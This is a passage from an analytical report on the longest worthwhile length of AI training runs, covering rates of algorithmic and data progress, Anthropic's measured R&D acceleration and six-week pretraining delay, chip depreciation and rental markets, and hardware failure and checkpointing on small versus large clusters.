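Some higher estimates may also count the same gain twice. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms and more efficient use of hardware together gave a gain of about 4x a year. The blog post gives the example of a company whose utilization drops from 60% to 40% when it enlarges its cluster, and whose engineers then restore it to 60%. The company might credit them with a 1.5x improvement in efficiency, but in the identity for compute, MFU has only returned to its earlier value, and the growth came from the extra chips.

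The same post includes a test that does not require separating hardware progress from software progress. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing time to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold, or 2.5x a year from all causes together, so 1/g was 13 months. This is one case with a very small model, but it measures what a developer with a fixed target cares about.

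### Better data

Part of the fall in cost came from better training text. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Millidge argues that the same is true across the field, and that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that growth in compute doesn't explain. Unlike the transformer's growing advantage, better text can help a developer who waits and then trains on the same budget.

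Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models on combinations of recipes and public datasets from different years. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while updating the recipe cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains overlapped, so updating both cut the compute about 15-fold rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give. The combined rate is 1.57x a year, which puts the longest useful run at 16 months.

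Patel and Han doubt that the split holds for large models. A small model has little capacity and benefits greatly from carefully selected text, while a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Some improvements to the recipe, such as those that keep training stable, show their value only in large runs. Most of the datasets were also selected from the same web crawl, and developers can filter a fixed stock of text only so many times.

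The experiment left out synthetic data, which can speed up progress for developers who are catching up. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Ho's review, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original. A developer content with last year's capabilities may therefore gain more from waiting than one at the frontier, who has no stronger model to copy.

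Developers can, however, change the data partway through a run. If they could apply every software gain as soon as it appeared, better chips would be the only reason to delay a run. At Emberson and Edelman's rates, the longest useful run would then be ln(1 + 1.099/0.300) / 1.099 = 1.40 years, or 16.8 months. This is well short of the 40 months that 1/0.300 gives, because the first months of a run use the oldest methods and contribute the least, so a developer loses little by giving them up to start later with better chips.

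For a developer who plans to train a model of fixed size without distillation, 8.6 months is probably too short. The small-scale measurements give 13 to 21 months, but they are the furthest from the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so they don't rule out 8.6 months.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Most of these estimates rest on models released before 2026, and progress may have sped up since. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

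The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a rate of improvement 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

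METR measured gains in capability, not how much compute a given capability requires. Frontier models improve partly because developers train them with more compute, about 5x more each year since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the recent acceleration. Post-training might explain some of it, but post-training gains give a developer little reason to delay the main run. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four capability measures show an acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

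If the total growth rate g doubled, the longest useful run would halve, from 8.6 months to 4.3. Doubling only the software part of g, from 3x to 9x a year, would shorten it to 4.8 months. The table shows how different rates would affect the size of a site, for runs that end on the same day. The slow case combines 1.35x hardware growth with 1.3x algorithmic progress.

| Run length | Chips needed, slow case (limit of 21 months) | Chips needed, Emberson and Edelman's rates (8.6 months) | Chips needed, doubled growth rate (4.3 months) |
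|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 58% | 71% | 101% |
| 12 months | 38% | 71% | 204% |
| 18 months | 34% | 95% | 550% |

In the slow case, an 18-month run needs about 4,100 H100s, compared with 12,200 for the three-month run in the Llama example. At the doubled rate, extending the run beyond three months saves less than 6% of the chips at best, and a year-long run needs twice as many as the three-month run. For anyone with a fixed finishing date, whether a longer run is worthwhile therefore depends on the rate of progress.

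How long a faster pace lasts depends on its cause. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below half after allowing for growth in Anthropic's computing power for experiments. By that argument, a shortage of chips for research would slow progress even if AI systems kept getting better at research.

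Developers elsewhere may benefit more slowly, because waiting helps only if better methods reach them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative before the assessment was published, on the grounds that this evidence could speed up other AI developers.

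## Records of past runs: how long developers have trained

Developers of the largest language models have typically trained for about three months, well short of the 8.6-month limit. Epoch AI studied 38 models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute at release, and estimated that their run lengths grew by 1.4x a year (90% range 1.3x to 1.5x). If that trend continued, runs would reach the limit around May 2027 (90% range August 2025 to September 2029).

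Epoch AI also credits longer runs with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. The share since 2020 looks smaller, roughly a fifth on a logarithmic scale, because run length has grown 1.4x a year and compute about 5x.

The table shows some of the largest models of their time, with run lengths from Epoch AI's list. Some figures are estimates. The last column gives the number of H100s that, at 40% utilization, would match each run's average speed.

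| Model | Released | Compute (FLOP) | Days | Equivalent H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1×10^23 | 15 | 600 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 6.3×10^23 | 38 | 490 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | 64 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 95 | 6,500 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | 100 | 14,600 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 89 | 12,500 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 | 90 | 114,000 |

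Most of the increase in run length happened before 2023. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, runs became six times as long and computing speed rose elevenfold. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, compute grew another 17-fold, but the run got slightly shorter. The six models on the list that used more than 10^25 FLOP each took between 89 and 104 days to train.

This makes the 2027 date doubtful. A trend line that grows 1.4x a year and reaches 8.6 months in 2027 would have been at about four months in February 2025, but Grok 3's run had taken three. Even if run length resumed growing at that rate from Grok 3's 90 days, it would not reach 8.6 months until spring 2028.

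The list ends in July 2025. The little public information on later runs doesn't suggest that they are getting longer. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model trained on 33.6 trillion tokens with about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Only 35 billion of its trillion parameters are used for any one token, so training took about 7×10^24 FLOP. Each of these chips is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Even at a tenth of their peak speed, they would have finished in about six weeks.

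Frontier developers have also had less need to lengthen their runs because individual data centers have grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year.

### A test against 95 runs

The 2023 critique of Sevilla and colleagues' model examined whether developers choose run lengths by weighing better chips against lost time. It started with 746 runs from Epoch AI's databases and excluded all but 95, mostly because the records didn't include a run length.

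The longest of the 95 training runs lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. With the growth rates used at the time, the model gave limits on run length of 42.6, 10.0, 9.1 and 5.4 months, depending on which kinds of progress it included. The longest run exceeded only the 5.4-month limit, which combines progress in hardware, software and budgets.

That longest run must be OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, and the 4,320 hours count only the time it spent training. The project took 296 days (9.7 months) from start to finish, so by calendar time it also exceeded the 9.1-month limit.

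The critique also found that developers used chips that were on average 2.5 years out of date. At the model's rate of hardware progress, such chips have about half the speed per dollar of the best available. Even large runs, those above 10^20 FLOP, used chips that were three years old on average.

If developers traded run length against hardware quality, longer runs should have used worse chips than shorter runs from the same year, because they had to start earlier. This pattern appears in the critique's data only for 2016, which has just four runs.

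Another of its tests is less convincing evidence that developers could have got more for their money by training longer. Among runs of more than 100 hours, run length explained 85% of the variation in compute per dollar. But compute per dollar is a chip's speed per dollar multiplied by run length, and some runs in the data were thousands of times longer than others, so the correlation would be strong however developers made their choices.

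Researchers associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said they don't plan this way because new chips and methods arrive in jumps that are hard to forecast. They also claimed, secondhand, that OpenAI lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware partway through.

These records are good evidence of how developers decide how long to train, but they don't show that the developers decided well. For anyone who already owns older chips and would use the same ones next year, software progress of 3x a year is the only reason to wait, so the longest useful run is 10.9 months rather than 8.6.

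Sevilla later replied that the limit still holds as an upper bound. He agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. A developer who also values an early release will choose a shorter run than the model's optimum, so the limit holds even if no one calculates it. He expected a limit of about a year to be roughly binding while progress continued at its recent pace.

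The reasoning is sound for a developer with a deadline, but three-month runs can't test it, because they are equally consistent with a nine-month limit, a two-year limit or no limit.

### Long runs on modest hardware

Developers with less computing power than the leading labs have carried out most of the longest language model training runs. On Epoch AI's list, Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 180 days. LG's EXAONE 4.0 took 133 days and used less than a hundredth of Grok 3's compute. About 600 H100s at 40% utilization could complete that run in the same time, in a facility drawing less than a megawatt.

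BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, is the best-documented case. The international collaboration BigScience trained it in 2022 on 384 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. The run took about three and a half months and used 1.08 million chip-hours. Meta's OPT-175B, released two months earlier, used slightly more compute but took only 33 days.

*BLOOM* (2022) reports that training used 433 megawatt-hours, an average of about 150 kilowatts. That figure matches the chips' rated power alone, so the servers and cooling would have added to it. One or two chips failed each week, but spare servers took over and the failures hardly slowed the run.

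A grant of computing time set the length of BigScience's run. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* that BigScience had 52 servers on a French public supercomputer for 18 weeks, and chose a model size that would fit. A developer looking for the smallest site that can train a given model has the reverse problem.

A later model, Lucie 7B, also trained for about three months on the same supercomputer, which by then had H100s. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the run took 574,564 chip-hours. That is an average of about 260 of the 1,456 chips installed. The site was much larger than the run needed because other scientists were using the rest of the machine.

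The Swiss model Apertus 70B also took roughly three months to train, on up to 4,096 chips of the public supercomputer Alps. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers temporarily moved more servers to the project to meet release deadlines, rather than letting the run take longer.

These records are therefore weak evidence of how long a developer would train if its priority were keeping the site small. Commercial labs were competing for customers, while the academic projects had compute allocations that ran out or release dates to meet. None of these developers accepted a year's delay to stay under a power limit. Few developers have had a reason to try an 18-month run, so the lack of such runs doesn't show that they are impractical.

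Chip counts alone don't identify such developers either, because a cluster of modest size can finish training quickly if its chips are fast. Arcee trained its model Trinity Large on 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, about as many chips as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, but B300s are much faster than DeepSeek's chips.

### Changing the recipe during a run

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019, and made more than twenty major changes during the run. This is far from Sevilla and colleagues' assumption that a developer fixes the training recipe on the first day.

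This was a large project. At its peak, OpenAI used 1,536 GPUs to update the network and about as many again to run it in practice games. The project took ten months because its engineers were still developing the system and the game kept changing. They lost time to restarts and to changes they had to undo, so only 180 of the project's 296 days count as training.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call their method "surgery". To widen a layer of the network, they gave the new units random incoming connections and set the outgoing ones to zero. The system therefore played exactly as before until further training put the new units to use. In August 2018 they enlarged the network from 44 million parameters to 157 million. The method that preserved play exactly didn't work for that change, so they gave the new connections small random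 values instead.

Without surgery, OpenAI would have had to start training again from scratch after each change. Berner and colleagues estimate that twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months, although OpenAI would probably have made fewer changes in that case.

OpenAI's second run started from scratch and beat the patched network in only two months, with a fifth of the compute. It shows that a run started later can overtake a long one, but not all of the saving came from better training methods. Many of the changes gave the system new information about the game or kept up with new versions of it, and the second run also skipped the failed experiments.

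OpenAI needed the long training run to find the final recipe, but a developer with a small site often takes its methods from other labs' publications. Those methods improve whether or not the developer is training, so it has more to gain from starting late than OpenAI did.

Berner and colleagues also estimated how long the second run would have taken on less hardware. In tests of early training, cutting both the data per step and the number of machines to an eighth slowed progress by a factor of only 2.5. At that rate, the two-month run would have taken five months on an eighth of the machines and used less than a third of the machine time. They suspected it would have taken longer, because using more data per step seemed to help more later in training.

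Developers of language models also change their training recipes during a run. Marin, a project that trains models in the open, did so repeatedly with a 32-billion-parameter model. About a tenth of the way through, it ran short of newer Google chips and moved the run to older ones. The move took only a small change to how the software managed memory, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

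Marin also changed the architecture. By step 80,000 of the run's 192,000, training had become unstable, and neither new settings nor a different optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) had fixed it. The team then added normalization to the attention layers, which relate words to one another, and kept the existing parameters. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the run's total, and the instability disappeared.

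Better data can still make a large difference near the end of a run. Marin trained the last sixth of its run twice from the same checkpoint. The second time, it used cleaner mathematical text, added some Python code and shuffled the data better. The model's score rose from 29% to 43% on a coding test and from 55% to 69% on a set of school mathematics problems. Part of the improvement came from correcting mistakes, since the first version's data had accidentally included questions from the mathematics test. But Marin repeated only a sixth of the training instead of starting again.

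Arcee made a similar choice with Trinity Large. Its engineers had developed a better way of mixing documents into each training step, and they introduced it for the last 15% of the run instead of saving it for their next model. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says the change made training much steadier. A software upgrade during the run also made training about 5% faster.

The size of the network is harder to change. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, trained a 14-layer network on only tens of billions of tokens, then stacked two copies of it to make the 28-layer LongCat-Flash. In its experiments, models grown this way did better than models that started at full size, but the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) warns that training the small model for too long can make the large one learn less efficiently. This favors growing the network early in the run, before most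 new methods have appeared.

BigScience ran into this limit while training BLOOM. During the run, other researchers published the 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. BigScience responded by adding 25 billion tokens, for a total of 366 billion. It could add them because it had planned to reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, over 410 billion tokens. But according to the correction, BLOOM should have been smaller and trained on far more text, and BigScience could not shrink it without starting over.

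A long run therefore becomes obsolete more slowly than it does in the model. If most progress comes from data, the longest useful run will be closer to 16.8 months, the figure for a fully updatable recipe. If most progress comes from changes to the network's size or basic design, it will be closer to 8.6 months, the figure for a fixed recipe.

Developers can also resume training after a run has finished. The Apertus team built its next version by training the existing models further on new data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) estimates that this took roughly 2 million chip-hours and 1.1 gigawatt-hours, compared with about 5 gigawatt-hours for the original training. The estimate leaves out some unlogged phases and the later tuning. A site with 1,000 of the same chips could do that much training in about twelve weeks, if the developer accepts a model of the same size.

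## Market evidence: ageing chips and the price of a late model

A developer that can choose its run length has financial reasons to avoid an 18-month run. The chips lose value during the run, they can't do other work, and the model comes out late. Judging by 2026 prices, the first two add little to the cost of a slow run. The delay can cost a great deal or almost nothing, depending on whether the developer has competitors.

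### How long chips keep their value

Companies depreciate their servers, which means they count a share of the purchase price as a cost in each year they expect to use them. Alphabet and Microsoft both extended the expected life of their servers from four years to six in their 2023 accounts. Meta extended its estimate to five and a half years in 2025. That same year, Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly.

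The assumed lifespan of a chip has a large effect on reported profits. A $30,000 chip adds $5,000 a year to expenses if its cost is spread over six years, and $10,000 a year if spread over three. In 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by overestimating how long their chips last. He pointed to Nvidia's product cycle of two to three years.

Rental prices for most of 2026 were evidence against Burry's view. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives figures from the trading platform Ornn. An hour on an H100, which came out in September 2022, cost $3.28 in early September 2026, up 22% from $2.69 a month before. An hour on the newer B200 cost $6.75. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic but cost only 2.1 times as much to rent, so customers were paying slightly more per FLOP for the older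 chip.

The A100 dates from 2020 but is still on sale. In July 2026, Compute Exchange opened a market for used A100s and H100s, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

But the H100's rent was high partly because newer chips were scarce. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a rating of companies that rent out chips, reported that GPU supply had "gone to zero". Two months later there was a surplus, which The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes as sudden. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that SpaceX cut its rents for Blackwell chips by almost 30%. The H100's record supports a useful life of at least four years, but the high rent a chip earns in a shortage may fall sharply within a few months.

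For a slow run, the dispute matters less than it seems to. The table shows how much of its purchase price each new chip would lose during the Llama example, under two accounting lives and under an assumed 30% annual fall in value.

| Run length | H100s needed | Six-year life | Three-year life | Value falls 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12,200 | 4% | 8% | 9% |
| 1 year | 3,050 | 17% | 33% | 30% |
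| 2 years | 1,525 | 33% | 67% | 51% |
| 3 years | 1,017 | 50% | 100% | 66% |

Each chip loses more value in a longer run, but there are fewer chips. The total loss in every row equals the price of about 510 new chips if chips have a six-year life, or about 1,020 if they have a three-year life. If value instead falls by a steady 30% a year, the three-year run is cheaper, losing the equivalent of 670 new chips compared with 1,040 for the three-month run. This is because chips lose value fastest when new, and the three-month run uses more of them. This assumes that the developer sells the chips or uses them for other work when the run ends.

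A short accounting life also does not justify long runs for a developer with a deadline and a fixed budget. Even chips depreciated over three years lose only a third of their book value in the first year, well short of the roughly 80% a year that would make a longer run worthwhile at the 2022 rates of progress.

### Obsolete chips and broken chips

A chip can lose its market value because it wears out or because newer chips make it uncompetitive. Only wear is a serious problem for a run already under way. A working chip with no resale value still does as many FLOP per second as when it was installed, and the run can finish on it.

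A chip can also be much newer than its design. An H100 bought new in 2025 has had little time to wear out, but it is as obsolete as one from 2022. A three-year run that starts on H100s at the end of 2026 would finish more than seven years after the design came out, which is longer than any of the accounting lives above. A three-year run on a design released this year would finish when that design was younger than the H100 is now.

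The cost of electricity alone is unlikely to make owners retire their H100s soon. An H100 draws 1.45 kilowatts, which costs about 15 cents an hour at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while renters paid $2.74 an hour in October 2026. Staff, buildings and idle hours add to the owner's costs, but the rent could fall a long way before switching the chip off made sense.

An owner short of power has a stronger reason to replace old chips. Nvidia rates its eight-chip B200 server at about 14.3 kilowatts, or roughly 2.0 kilowatts per chip with cooling included. At the September rents, B200s earned about 45% more per kilowatt than H100s. Keeping old chips therefore loses the most income at sites short of power, which are also the sites with a reason to run slowly, though the extra income from replacing the chips has to pay for the new ones.

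### The same chip-hours, fast or slow

The Llama example takes 26.7 million chip-hours, which is 36,600 H100s for a month or 3,050 for a year. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two mid-October rents, $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions and $3.53 for the median advertised price. Whether the run takes a month or a year, it costs $73 million at the transaction price and $94 million at the advertised price, so the rent the developer negotiates affects the bill more than the speed of training does.

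The month-long run costs $73 million almost at once, while the year-long run costs about $6 million a month. At 10% interest, spreading the payments over the year is worth roughly $3 million.

Spreading payments over a year also exposes the developer to changes in rent. If rents rose 22% after two months, as they did in the month to early September, the other ten months would cost $13 million more. A fall as steep as SpaceX's price cut would save about $18 million. A fixed contract removes this risk but can be hard to get out of. In *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, The Information reports brokers' accounts of AI startups that may have committed to more servers than they could use.

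Training each model on a small cluster for a year doesn't reduce the total work a fleet of chips can do, but it delays the first finished models. Suppose a company has 36,600 H100s and wants to train twelve models of this size in a year. It can train them one after another on the whole fleet, or all at once on twelve clusters of 3,050, and either way it has twelve models by the end of December. Training them in sequence produces the first model by the end of January, and each later run can use lessons from the earlier ones. If the company trains them all at once, it has no model to sell or learn from until the end of the year.

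A company with only 3,050 chips can't make that choice. It can train only one model a year, and during the run it has no chips for experiments, serving customers or testing fixes.

Mistakes also take longer to find on a small cluster, because some become visible only after a certain amount of training. If a fault in the data shows up a fifth of the way through, both clusters have wasted the same 5.3 million chip-hours, worth about $15 million, but the large cluster has lost six days and the small one 73. Marin decided to repeat the last sixth of its run, which would take five days in a month-long run and two months in a year-long one.

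The cost of other mistakes depends on how quickly people notice them. If engineers take a week to spot a wrong setting, the large cluster wastes $17 million of computing and the small one $1.4 million. Slow training gives the staff more time to think per dollar spent, which helps an inexperienced team on a tight budget if it can accept finishing late.

### How quickly a lead disappears

Amodei estimated in an essay on November 30, 2026, that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

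Given those gaps, stretching a three-month run to six months could erase a US company's lead over its nearest rival. Stretching it to a year would delay the model by nine months, enough to lose most or all of a lead over Chinese developers as well. Amodei has an interest in presenting the race as close, since that makes Anthropic's restraint look like a bigger sacrifice. But release dates broadly support his account. Grok 4 and GPT-5, for example, came out a month apart.

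Developers sometimes accept delays. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that a security breach in 2026 forced the company to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does this and sometimes doesn't. These statements don't include an estimate of what a month's delay costs.

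Share prices don't clearly show what a late model costs a company either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced a delay to its next model, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). The rise is weak evidence that investors thought the delay harmless, because the essay announcing it also contained other news and the shares had been below their launch price the week before.

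### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the main training run, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of its model weights (the trained parameters) and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). No incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

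If Anthropic's training methods improve by 3x a year, six weeks of progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by 12%. A three-month run would then be 11 days shorter, so an equally capable model would arrive about a month late instead of six weeks late. A slower run that started in November with fixed training methods would recover none of that time.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how far the six-week delay would push back a different date, the arrival of AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The median in its model is only 2 to 3 days, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

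The figure is small because Anthropic delayed one run but continued its research. In the AI Futures model, progress depends heavily on AI systems helping to develop their successors. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to study a rule that would make companies wait before using each new AI system for research. They explain that research continues during the wait with the best system already in use, which is only slightly behind. The same reasoning probably explains most of why the delay here is only 2 to 3 days. Researchers keep finding better methods in November and December, and the January run starts with them.

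Delays add up when they apply to every model. Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait after each new model would postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Each wait slows the research behind the next model, which then arrives later and is followed by its own wait.

The estimate is somewhat reassuring for a developer that slows one run and keeps its other chips and staff busy with research. It would still release that model late and might lose customers, but its long-term progress would slow very little. A developer that made every run nine months longer would be closer to the situation Gould and Bostock studied, because its researchers would always be working with an older model.

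The estimate is even less reassuring for a developer whose only cluster is busy with the run, since most of its experiments would have to stop. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, another proposal from the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make their models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the rapid, AI-driven acceleration they expect, which gives an idea of how much computing power for research matters.

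The model also leaves out the commercial cost of being late. It assumes that computing power grows on a fixed schedule, as ronbodkin (2026) notes in *AI Takeoff*, so a company that loses sales still buys just as many chips. In practice, a company that falls nine months behind may have less money for the next cluster.

### Developers with no one to beat

A state training a model for its own ministries, or a university laboratory studying how training works, loses no customers by finishing late. If it trains for a year instead of three months, it gives up nine months' use of the model, but it pays about the same for chip-hours and its site needs a quarter of the power. For such a developer, the smaller site is likely to be worth the wait if a large grid connection would take more than nine months to arrive.

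Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, so a developer would spend $73 million training an equivalent only if it needed something the download can't provide, such as control over the training data.

States often have rivals. Amodei argues against stopping AI development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, and a government that wants to build AI before its rivals will be as reluctant to wait as any company.

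A general pause would change this calculation. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. It said the mechanism would hold only if all the leading developers took part and could show that they had slowed down. During such a pause, a developer who secretly kept training would lose little by being slow, because nobody else would be moving ahead. Published methods would probably improve more slowly too, which would lengthen the longest useful run. A two-year run at a small site could therefore make sense for someone evading a pause, although it makes little sense in the race of 2026.

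## Failure logs: what small and very large clusters lose to breakdowns

The failure logs that developers have published mostly suggest that hardware failures are a smaller problem for small clusters than for large ones, even when the small cluster has to run for two years. For a given amount of computation, both can expect about the same number of failures, but each failure wastes far less computing on the small cluster.

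### Why one failure stops every chip

Training is synchronous, so when one chip stops responding, all the others have to wait for its results. Engineers or automatic systems have to detect the stall, find the faulty server and replace it with a spare before the run can resume from its last checkpoint.

Checkpoints limit the loss from each failure to the recovery time plus the repeated work. If failures occur at random, the repeated work averages half the interval between checkpoints.

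Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 466 interruptions during a 54-day stretch of Llama 3.1 405B's training on 16,384 H100s. Forty-seven were planned, for purposes such as firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours, and hardware was the confirmed or suspected cause of about 78% of them. Other papers often quote 2.78 hours, a figure that also counts the planned interruptions.

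Effective training time stayed above 90%, so the average interruption took up less than 17 minutes. Automatic systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to do significant work by hand only three times.

### The same number of failures on any cluster

Suppose that each chip, together with its share of the server and network, causes λ failures per hour on average. If a run needs C chip-hours, N chips take C/N hours to finish it. The expected number of failures is then

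**failures = λ × N × (C/N) = λ × C**

Using half as many chips halves the number of failures per day but doubles the length of the run, so the total number of failures stays the same.

The cost of each failure does depend on the size of the cluster, because a failure stops all N chips. If every failure costs t hours, then

**share of time lost = λ × N × t**

This is the same as t divided by the cluster's mean time to failure, which is 1/(λN).

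In Meta's case, 2,048 chips would need 432 days to supply the same chip-hours as 16,384 chips in 54 days. The smaller cluster could also expect 419 interruptions, about 25 hours apart. If each interruption wastes 15 minutes, both clusters lose 105 hours, which is 8% of the large cluster's run and 1% of the small one's. The large cluster loses 1.7 million chip-hours and the small one about 0.2 million.

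Faults that slow a chip without stopping it also waste more computing time in larger clusters, where thousands of chips may have to wait for the slow one at every step. Slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that chips use to exchange data.

The derivation assumes that both sites have the same failure rate per chip and the same recovery time. Published logs show how accurate each assumption is.

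### How often to save a checkpoint

A developer can reduce the repeated work by saving more often, but training may have to pause for each save. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, give a formula for the result. For a long run that never has to queue for chips, it is

**effective training time ≈ [1 − (u + Δ/2) / M] / (1 + w/Δ)**

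M is the mean time to failure, u is the time a restart takes, Δ is the interval between checkpoints and w is the pause for each save. The top line subtracts the time lost to failures, and the bottom line accounts for the pauses. The approximation works only if the time lost per failure is much shorter than M. It was accurate to within about 5% for simulated jobs on about 8,000 chips.

To find the best interval, compare the two costs that depend on it. Pauses take up a share w/Δ of the time, and repeated work takes up Δ/(2M). Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the Young-Daly interval:

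**Δ = √(2 × w × M)**

The table applies both formulas to Llama 3's failure rate, assuming that each restart takes five minutes.

| Chips | Pause for each save | Best interval | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 5 minutes | 43 minutes | 77% |
| 2,048 | 5 minutes | 2 hours | 92% |
| 16,384 | 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 93% |
| 2,048 | 10 seconds | 22 minutes | 98% |

A large cluster that saves a checkpoint in ten seconds does about as well as a cluster one-eighth its size that takes five minutes. Fast saving therefore removes much, but not all, of the small cluster's advantage.

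A small cluster can also save at the wrong interval and lose little time. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of a 102-billion-parameter model in South Korea on 480 Nvidia B200 chips. For most of the run, the cluster saved every 2.2 hours, three times the best interval of 45 minutes. Saving and repeated work took about 2.2% of the time, and the best interval would have reduced this to 1.3%. On Meta's 16,384 chips, repeated work alone would have taken more than a third of the time if the cluster had saved every 2.2 hours.

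### Failure rates differ more by site than by size

Kokolis and colleagues analyzed 11 months of data from two of Meta's research clusters, covering 4 million jobs and more than 150 million A100-hours. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 eight-chip servers per day, while the smaller had 2.34, possibly because its users ran less demanding jobs.

Kokolis and colleagues use the higher rate to project 1.8 hours between failures for a job on 16,384 chips and 14 minutes on 131,072. They checked the trend on jobs of up to 4,096 chips, so both figures are extrapolations. Llama 3's training run averaged 3.1 hours between failures on 16,384 chips, noticeably better than the projection.

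Smaller clusters vary at least as much. BLOOM's training run had one or two chip failures a week on 384 chips. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that Meta's OPT-175B had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 chips. On Lablup's cluster, training ended abnormally every 56 hours on average. The table converts these records to a common scale, where a higher number means fewer failures. It also includes a 32,000-chip job that Meta described in 2026.

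| Log | Chips | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 32,000–65,000 |
| Lablup | 480 | 27,000 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | about 8,000 |
| Meta research cluster, smaller | 8,000 | 82,000 |
| Meta research cluster, larger | 16,000 | 30,000 |
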